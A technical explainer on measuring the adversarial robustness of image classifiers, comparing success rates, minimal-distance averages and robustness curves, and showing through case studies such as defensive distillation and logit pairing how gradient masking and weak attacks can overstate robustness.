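In 2018, Su and colleagues used distances to ask whether image classifiers had become less robust as they became more accurate. They took 18 well-known ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017), none of them trained to resist attacks. They tested each network on the same 1,000 random validation images, leaving out any that it misclassified. They attacked each image with no target, with a random target, and with the least likely class as the target.

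For L-infinity they used the gradient sign method with many small steps, and for L2 the Carlini-Wagner attack, each with a binary search for the smallest perturbation. With targets, both attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every network, so success rates couldn't rank the networks. The one-step gradient sign method couldn't rank them either, because it reached a random target less than 3% of the time at every setting. The distances did differ. For random targets, Su and colleagues fitted this line:

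average L-infinity distance = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(classification error)

AlexNet misclassifies 43.1% of images, and its distance on the line is 0.038, or about ten levels out of 255. NASNet misclassifies 17.3%, and its distance is 0.011, or about three levels. Halving the error reduces the distance by about 0.02, more than half of AlexNet's distance. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks by distance, although only one had lower accuracy.

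The same trend appeared in L2 distances and CLEVER scores, and in attacks that targeted the least likely class. It also held when Su and colleagues used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. This restriction matters because a weak network is probably right mainly on easy images, which may also be harder to attack. Su and colleagues suggest that accurate networks are more sensitive to fine differences, such as those between dog breeds, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity.

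The fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses only six networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beat any of them on both accuracy and distance. Selecting networks this way guarantees a downward slope, because if a more accurate network also had a larger distance, the less accurate one wouldn't be on the frontier. The data determine only the shape of the fall. There is still some evidence of a conflict between accuracy and distance, since a single network that was best on both would have reduced the frontier to one point.

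The other networks fit the trend less well. MobileNet-0.50-160 classifies only 59.1% of images correctly, about as many as AlexNet, but is among the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks had slightly larger L-infinity distances, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate. Su and colleagues conclude that a network's design matters more for robustness than its size.

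The line also can't extend to more accurate models. It reaches zero at an error of about 12% and is negative below that, but a distance can't be negative. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ImageNet model had an error of 9% by 2022.

### Accuracy and robustness in later models

Su and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, which can beat AlexNet on both measures. The feature-denoising network described earlier is ten points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images, and it withstood most of Qin and colleagues' attacks with random targets at 16/255, or 0.063. Its median distance, as measured by that attack, was therefore above 0.063, while the fitted average for AlexNet was 0.038. The two tests used different images and attacks, but networks can clearly exceed the 2018 frontier.

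Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy compared with ordinary training of the same network. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. For 90 of them, published results included the accuracy of exactly the same architecture after ordinary training. The table shows the average difference in accuracy for those 90 models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

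| Dataset and budget | Exact matches | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

Every exactly matched CIFAR model was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart. On ImageNet, the best result was a gain of 0.39 points. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections, so differences in training recipes may account for part of each gap.

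Newer robust models have nevertheless improved in both clean accuracy and robustness. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The most robust one has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. NASNet is about four points more accurate on clean images, but according to Su and colleagues' line, an attacker needs a perturbation of less than 4/255 on average to make the model output a random target. As of July 2026, the leaderboard behind these figures had no models from after 2024.

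To study the effect of larger models and more data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They fitted curves to the results and used them to choose efficient settings for larger runs. A network of 79 million parameters reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Their largest run, on 500 million images, used more computation and raised these figures to 93.68% and 73.71%.

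The gains come slowly, and the curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The average person in Bartoldson and colleagues' labelling study would also have scored about 90%, assuming that people correctly label every attacked image that the network does. Images that no longer fit their labels may therefore explain much of the predicted shortfall from 100%. The curves come from one family of networks on one dataset, and the researchers want them tested on others.

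Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust must reduce its accuracy. Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues, who concluded from a 2019 theoretical analysis that the conflict is inherent, and Pang and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two.

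## When do the success rate and the average distance rank models differently?

The success rate and the average distance both summarise the minimal distances d, and the mean distance is the area under the robustness curve. If S(ε) is a perfect attacker's success rate at budget ε, the height of the curve is 1 − S(ε), and the identity takes two lines to derive:

d = ∫₀^∞ 1[d > ε] dε

E[d] = ∫₀^∞ P(d > ε) dε = ∫₀^∞ (1 − S(ε)) dε

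In the first line, 1[d > ε] is 1 for budgets ε below d and 0 otherwise, so it adds up to d over all budgets. The second line averages over inputs.

A success rate therefore describes the curve at one budget, while the mean depends on the whole curve. If one model's curve is never below another's, its mean and median distances are at least as large and its success rate is never higher, so the measures can disagree only if the curves cross. When they cross, each model has the lower success rate at some budgets, so the mean and the success rate must rank the models differently at some of them.

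### An example with ten inputs

Suppose researchers test two models on ten inputs. Model A has a minimal distance of 0.1 on six inputs and 2.4 on the other four. Model B has a minimal distance of 0.8 on all ten.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1.02 | 0.80 | A |
| Median distance | 0.1 | 0.8 | B |
| Success rate at ε = 0.5 | 60% | 0% | B |
| Success rate at ε = 1 | 60% | 100% | A |

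The curves cross at 0.8. For budgets between 0.1 and 0.8, B's curve is 60 percentage points higher than A's, which adds an area of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Between 0.8 and 2.4, A's curve is 40 points higher, which adds an area of 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64. A's mean is therefore higher by 0.64 − 0.42 = 0.22.

B is the better choice if attackers are expected to stay below 0.5, because it never fails at that budget. If attackers can reach 1, A is better because it withstands four attacks in ten. The mean alone is not enough to choose between them, since A's higher mean comes entirely from budgets above 0.8.

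### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

An early paper gave the two kinds of measure separate names. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, start from the untargeted L-infinity distance ρ at each input and define:

adversarial frequency: φ = P(ρ ≤ ε)

adversarial severity: μ = E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε]

Frequency is the untargeted success rate at budget ε. Severity is the average distance over the inputs where an attack within the budget succeeds, and a smaller value is worse. In the ten-input example with a budget of 1, model A has a frequency of 60% and a severity of 0.1, while model B has 100% and 0.8. Model B fails more often, but model A's failures take much smaller perturbations. Severity equals the ordinary mean only when the budget covers every input.

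Bastani and colleagues leave inputs beyond the budget out of the severity because they don't care how robust a model is once it is robust enough. Any average over only the successful attacks, including severity, can therefore look worse when a model improves. Suppose three images have distances of 2, 18 and 18 on the 255-level colour scale, and the budget is 20. The frequency is 100% and the severity is 12.7. If a defence raises the two distances of 18 to 21, the frequency falls to 33%, but the severity falls to 2 because only the weakest image is left in the average. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency "typically the more important metric" and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies.

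The two numbers can also be combined into a single mean by counting every distance above ε as ε. This mean is (1 − φ)ε + φμ, which is the area under the robustness curve up to the budget.

Bastani and colleagues compared two attacks on LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, with a budget of 20 levels. The older attack was the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues. The newer one, by Bastani and colleagues, searches only the region around the image where each ReLU unit stays on or off, as it is for the image itself. The network is linear in that region, and the attack finds the nearest input there that the network assigns to the runner-up class. The table gives the results after two rounds of fine-tuning the network on the adversarial examples from each attack.

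| Network | Older attack: frequency | Older attack: severity | New attack: frequency | New attack: severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 11.9 | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on older attack | 0.99% | 10.9 | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on new attack | 1.12% | 12.2 | 5.03% | 11.7 |

Under the older attack, the two measures rank the fine-tuned networks differently. The network fine-tuned on the older attack fails less often, but its failures take smaller perturbations on average, and the two curves cross. The disagreement is slight, since the networks fail on 99 and 112 of the 10,000 test images. Under the new attack, which finds several times as many adversarial examples, the network fine-tuned on that attack clearly fails less often, with 503 failures against 697. Its failures take slightly smaller perturbations on average than the other network's, possibly because fine-tuning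 moved some of the more distant failures beyond the perturbation budget.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a larger network lowered the frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6%, but raised the severity from 2.82 levels to 3.88. The mean distance over all images, with distances above 20 counted as 20, rose from 9.4 to 10.4. The frequency doesn't reflect most of this gain, because many images that became harder to attack could still be attacked well within the budget. Both versions were still very weak, since their failures occurred at an average distance of less than four levels.

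### Matching the measure to the attack

As with Su and colleagues' 18 ImageNet networks, only distances can rank models when an attack has no limit and always succeeds.

Fixed-budget attacks have the opposite problem. They do not search for perturbations smaller than the budget, so the size of the perturbation they return is a poor estimate of the minimum. Bastani and colleagues could not use the one-step gradient sign method to measure severity, because every adversarial example it found had an L-infinity distance of exactly 20. To estimate the minimum with such an attack, a researcher has to repeat it at different budgets.

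For attacks without a limit on distance, Carlini and colleagues consider the plot of success rate against distance the most useful result, and the mean or median distance the most useful single number. They want the plot to extend to budgets at which the attack succeeds on every input. A curve that levels off before 100%, or a success rate that falls as the budget grows, suggests a problem with the attack.

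The same measures work for targeted attacks outside ordinary classification. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested face-verification models, which extract features from two photographs and accept that they show the same person if the features are close enough. In an impersonation attack, the attacker alters one person's photograph until the model accepts it as a particular other person. *RobFR* reports the success rate, the median of the smallest successful budgets, and the curve.

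All three depend on the threshold for "close enough". A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but makes it easier to avoid being recognised. Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold by a standard procedure on a common set of photographs, so that no model gains an advantage from an unusually strict or lenient setting.

### The case for whole curves

Rankings can change only where curves cross, so several researchers have proposed publishing the curves. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) formally defines such a curve as the function that gives a classifier's error under attack for each budget, given a norm and a distribution of inputs. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) argue in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that measures taken at a single point miss properties needed for a reliable comparison.

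*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) plotted accuracy curves for 16 models under 15 attacks. On CIFAR-10, under untargeted white-box attacks in L-infinity, the defence TRADES was more accurate than plain adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. The older summary measures did not show this reversal. Under a gradient sign attack that takes many small steps, TRADES had both the larger median distance (0.037 against 0.030) and the higher accuracy at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%).

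Elsewhere in their results, the median distance and the accuracy at 8/255 rank models differently. The table compares two defences under DeepFool. Convex is a training method designed to make robustness provable, and ADP trains a group of networks to make different mistakes.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Median L-infinity distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.015 | 32.9% |
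| ADP | 94.1% | 0.016 | 28.7% |

ADP starts almost 28 points ahead of Convex on unmodified images. The two are nearly level at 50% by a budget of about 0.015, and Convex leads by four points at 8/255, or 0.031. Curves often cross because one defence gives up accuracy on unmodified images but then loses less as the budget grows.

The choice of attack matters more here than the choice of measure. Under the many-step gradient sign attack, ADP's median distance drops to 0.008 and its accuracy at 8/255 drops to 12.2%. Convex's figures hardly change, so Convex leads on both measures under this attack.

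An undefended network can even look better than an adversarially trained one because its clean accuracy is higher. Dong and colleagues built adversarial examples on the TRADES network and tested them on other networks. Under one such attack at 8/255, an undefended network kept 73.3% accuracy and an adversarially trained one kept 70.0%, although the adversarially trained network had the larger median distance (0.056 against 0.052). Without any attack, the undefended network had 92.6% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 87.3%. The transferred examples were too weak at that budget to overcome this difference.

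Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries an attack uses. That curve shows how much work the attack needs, which matters if attackers can make only a few queries, but not how close the nearest adversarial example is.

### How often rankings change

Scionis and colleagues measured how much a ranking depends on the budget. They ran AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks, at ten budgets and ranked the models at each one. On CIFAR-10 in L2, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places over the range of budgets. On ImageNet in L-infinity, all ten models moved by at least two places.

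These counts include changes in rank that mean little. Near a budget of zero, the models are ranked mostly by clean accuracy, and at very large budgets few images are left to separate them. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images, so a gap of a percentage point or two between models next to each other in the ranking could also be due to chance.

Some of the changes are too large for that explanation. The next table compares the models' robust accuracy at the usual L2 budget of 0.5 with their Defense Optimality Index, the score used for the cross-norm rankings above, which is based on the area under the curve. Both columns use Scionis and colleagues' largest package of attacks, and the ranks are out of 20.

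| CIFAR-10 model | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | Index | Rank by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| C2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4 | 4 |
| C19 | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C8 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |

At the customary budget of 0.5, C8 is eight points less accurate than C19, but its mean distance is 24% larger. Accuracy at that budget alone would place C8 in the bottom half. C11 ranks first on both measures, so crossing curves don't make every comparison uncertain.

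Two models can also be nearly tied at one budget and differ at others. In L-infinity on ImageNet, the robust accuracies of models I3 and I9 at 4/255 are 54.1% and 54.0%, a difference of one image. Their index scores are 75.0 and 83.9, so I9's mean distance is 12% larger.

### Reducing the curve to one score

The Defense Optimality Index removes the need to choose a budget. It divides a model's mean distance by that of the defence frontier, a hypothetical best model that Scionis and colleagues build from the largest distance on each input. The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks models exactly as their mean distances do. It also shares the mean's main weakness, since a few very robust inputs can outweigh many vulnerable ones.

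If models A and B from the ten-input example are the only models in the pool, the frontier has six distances of 0.8 and four of 2.4, with a mean of 1.44. Model A scores 1.02/1.44 = 71% and model B scores 0.80/1.44 = 56%. If A's four large distances fall from 2.4 to 1.7, A's mean becomes 0.74 and the frontier's becomes 1.16, so A scores 64% and B scores 69%. This reverses their order, although neither model's success rate changes at any budget below 1.7.

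A single input can also change the scores a lot. If one of A's four large distances were 10 instead of 2.4, A would score 81% and B would drop from 56% to 36%, although B has not changed. Pixel values are bounded, which limits real distances, but for CIFAR-10 the argument from the solid grey image still allows untargeted L2 distances of up to about 28, more than fifty times the usual budget.

Replacing every distance above a cap with the cap itself would limit the effect of such inputs. In the original example, B has the higher capped mean for any cap between 0.1 and 1.85, and A has the higher capped mean for larger caps. Someone still has to choose the cap, as with the budget for a success rate, but the ranking depends less abruptly on the cap than on that budget.

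Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small perturbations or large ones, and they advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose. They also note that the index depends on the pool of models, and they have published a fixed pool so that later scores are comparable. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was the same whether the attacks used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. This is good evidence that more computation would change the rankings little, but not that the mean is the right summary.

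### The dispute over average certified radius

Research on provable robustness has already had this argument. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation with an L2 length below the following radius changes the answer:

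R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is zero at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. This average is a proven lower bound on the mean untargeted distance.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the average certified radius. It proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius, however large, if the test uses enough noisy copies. The test needs many copies because it estimates p from them, and only a large sample can show that p is very close to 1.

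They illustrate this with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, with p = 0.9.

| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, classifier with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the number of copies increases, the order of the two classifiers changes twice, and above 200 copies the constant classifier always has the larger average radius. With the usual 100,000 copies, the largest radius the test can certify is about 3.8σ, so the constant classifier averages about 1.9σ. The useful classifier's average can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28σ.

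On real models, the average gives most weight to images that are already easy. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same gain as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this. They started from ordinary training with noisy images, then discarded the hard images, showed the network the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool it. The table compares the result with ordinary noise training and CAT-RS, an earlier specialised method, on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The last four columns give the share of images that each model provably classifies correctly at each L2 radius.

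| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Discarding hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

The method that discards hard images has the highest average radius of the three but the lowest accuracy at radii 0 and 0.25. Such trade-offs have affected published claims. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted their models and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on average radius alone and did not improve accuracy at every radius.

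Sun and colleagues regard the gains at large radii as real progress. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the distribution of p if the number of noisy copies may vary.

Only part of their criticism applies to distances found by attacks, because the steep rise of Φ⁻¹ near 1 and the dependence on noisy copies are specific to smoothing. But any mean distance increases by the same amount whether one input's distance rises from 3.0 to 3.5 or another's rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and only the second change matters to someone defending against a perturbation budget of 0.5.

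### The case for one fixed budget

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy at a single budget for each norm and dataset. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) used the customary CIFAR-10 budgets for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. These budgets come from earlier research, which chose them so that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true class. That assumption is harder to defend for larger budgets, and a mean distance gives weight to all of them.

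A fixed budget also defines what a defence is supposed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues argue that if developers promise robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, only an adversarial example within 1.5 breaks that promise. On each of their leaderboards, Croce and colleagues test models with the kind of perturbation used to train them. They criticise an earlier benchmark partly because it tested defences against perturbations they weren't trained for and used excessively large ones.

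Models are also easier to compare because the leaderboard's maintainers run the standard attacks themselves instead of relying on each developer's figures. A new model can lower the Defense Optimality Index of existing models if it extends the frontier, but it doesn't change their robust accuracy.

How much a success rate at a fixed budget leaves out depends on where the models' curves cross. The curves for TRADES and adversarial training cross somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15, or 13 and 38 colour levels, well above the customary budget of 8. Noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so the upper part of that range has little practical meaning, and the ranking at 8/255 is more useful.

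Stopping at the customary L2 budget of 0.5 is harder to defend. Scionis and colleagues show that the curves of C9 and C19 cross at a larger L2 distance. The L-infinity budget of 8/255, which also rests on the assumption that the true class stays the same, allows L2 distances of up to 1.74. By that standard, at least some perturbations with an L2 size more than three times the 0.5 budget are fair tests, and a ranking at 0.5 leaves them out.

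## How can a weak attack make a model look robust on both measures?

Suppose five images have true minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. At a budget of 0.5, a perfect attack succeeds on two of them, so the success rate is 40%, and the mean distance is 0.6. Now suppose a weaker attack always returns a perturbation twice as large as necessary. It succeeds within the budget on only one image, so the success rate falls to 20% and the mean distance rises to 1.2. The model looks more robust on both measures, although only the attack has changed.

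A low success rate and a large distance are therefore not independent evidence of robustness if they come from the same search, because the search's errors affect both. A weak attack can make the mean distance smaller only if the mean leaves out failed attacks, as in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties.

The size of the error also varies between models, so a weak attack can lead to the wrong robustness ranking. A common cause is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them.

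### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It uses two networks of the same design:

1. Train the first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Use that network, still at temperature T, to compute class probabilities for every training image.
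3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T set to 1.

In step 3, the softmax receives 1/T of each logit, so the network has to learn much larger logits to give confident answers. In step 4, the division stops but the logits stay large. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

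Suppose the target's logit is 5 behind the leading one. With two classes, the target's probability is about 0.7%, and an attack can follow the gradient to raise it. If all logits are 100 times larger, the gap is 500 and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient of the probabilities is zero as well. An attack that follows this gradient never changes the original image. Scaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples are still as close as before.

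Carlini and Wagner attributed the failures of several older attacks to this zero gradient. One of these attacks was the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues, which worked again when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T or used the logit gap as the penalty. Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation with another of these attacks, which picks a few pixels at a time to change.

A version of that pixel attack used logits instead of probabilities and failed for a different reason. It gave every class equal weight, so it would not change a pixel if doing so raised the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Larger logits made this problem worse. The one-step gradient sign method failed even after dividing the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

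Their own attacks reached the target on every image. The table compares the mean distances for ordinary and distilled networks.

| Dataset and norm | Network | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, L2 | Distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | Distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
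| MNIST, L-infinity | Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | Distilled | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Ordinary | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Distilled | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.038 |

On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the distances for random targets by about 80% in both norms, so Carlini and Wagner understate the change when they conclude that distillation adds almost no value. But the distilled network was still very weak, since changing each colour value by about six levels out of 255 was enough to reach a random target.

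The 0.002 for the easiest target on distilled CIFAR-10 is probably a misprint and should be ignored. Every other distance in the table rose with distillation. On CIFAR-10, the minimal L2 distance is at most 55 times the minimal L-infinity distance, so 0.002 would imply an average L2 minimum of no more than 0.11, but the L2 attack found 0.36. Carlini and Wagner also rounded pixel values to whole levels, so the smallest possible change was 1/255, or 0.0039.

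Varying the temperature gives the clearest evidence against distillation. In the original MNIST tests, the attack success rate was 91% at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline with the old attack. With their L2 attack, the mean distance to random targets barely correlated with the temperature (−0.05). Higher temperatures made the old attack fail more often but did not make the network more robust.

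They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network, requiring the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by a set margin, and then gave the resulting images to the distilled network. With a margin of 40, nearly all the images fooled it. A margin of 20 was enough to fool another ordinary network.

Requiring such a margin can distort a success rate, which is why Su and colleagues had almost no success against the highly vulnerable MobileNet-0.50-160 when they required a margin of 40.

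### Adversarial logit pairing

Nonzero gradients can also mislead an attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of an image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, their network kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, compared with 3.9% for their version of plain adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

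Their attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. An attack that starts from the original image needs eight steps of the maximum size in a constant direction to reach the edge of the budget, so it had few steps left to correct any steps in the wrong direction.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the developers' evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy dropped significantly. Their own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and reached a random target on 98.6% of images. They plotted the loss around test images and found that the defence sometimes made the surface bumpier, so gradient descent needed more steps than on an ordinary network but still reached the target.

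The 27.9% and the 0.6% come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues used an Inception v3 network for their ImageNet results, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network from the official code release. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from unreleased models. The attack therefore refutes the robustness claim for the released network and makes it doubtful for the original one.

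Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the wider family of methods, including clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of two random unmodified images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy under L-infinity PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet attacks had random targets.

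| Network | Default settings | More and larger steps | Many restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing appears more robust than adversarial training under the default attack, but less robust under the strongest attack. The logit pairing network, released by Kannan and colleagues, is also far more accurate on unmodified images (72.0% against 41.2%), so it looks better in every respect under the default attack.

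The last column used 10,000 random starts per image on MNIST and 100 on Tiny ImageNet. Restarts help on a bumpy surface because only a few starting points may lead to an error. If one start in 1,000 leads to an error, a single run has a 99.9% chance of missing it, while the chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is less than 0.01%.

Adversarial logit pairing may still have a small real benefit. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a network trained with it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network trained with adversarial training alone. That difference is larger than sampling error on 1,000 images would usually produce. On Tiny ImageNet, adding the penalty to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, or two images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains came from real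 robustness or from a loss surface that was still too bumpy for their attack.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A standard package of attacks can fail in the same way. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that gives a network several copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise. Several of the network's internal layers then make separate predictions, and a rule called CrossMax combines them:

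1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Use the third-highest of the resulting scores for each class as its final score.

The reported robust accuracy, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defence had withstood AutoAttack. An attack with no perturbation limit, started from a blank image and aimed at "cat", also produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

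Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and found two obstacles to attacking it. The random noise changed the gradient from one run to the next, so they averaged the gradient over many runs. CrossMax masked the gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked the simpler network, and tested the full defence on the resulting images. The table shows the defence's accuracy as they added each change to the attack.

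| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, different step counts, logit-gap loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from only 100 images, so the sampling error on 10.9% is about six points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point gap between AutoAttack and the final result. The cat-like features were poor evidence of robustness. Robust models often have gradients that people can interpret, but this model also had them despite having little robustness.

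The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that made the defence look weaker than it was. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages the total could reach k × 8/255, and some perturbations were ten times too large. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them against the original defence and data with a separate program. The rule that attacks can only overstate robustness depends on checking every reported success in this way.

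### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several tests compare an attack's results with what a perfect attack would have to produce. Most come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

- As noted above, the success rate should rise with the budget until it reaches 100%. Su and colleagues' one-step attack fails this test, because its success rate for random targets fell as the budget grew.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million.
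- Attacks that don't use gradients should do no better than attacks that do. Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, it left 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with default settings left 70.6%.
- If a defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed once the researcher fixes the random choices. If it still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.
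- Random search should not find adversarial examples that the attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random points on each of about a hundred images.

A weak defence can still pass some of these tests. SPSA exposed the problem with logit squeezing, but its 54.1% was still far above the 5.0% that PGD reached with better settings and many restarts. Gradient-free attacks also do badly on randomised models, so they may fail where they are most needed. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and add that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy every item.

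One can also test the attack on a model with known adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues used a method by Zimmermann and colleagues that keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the attack from the original "Ensemble everything everywhere" evaluation found only 60%. This showed that the attack was too weak for this kind of network before anyone had built a better one.

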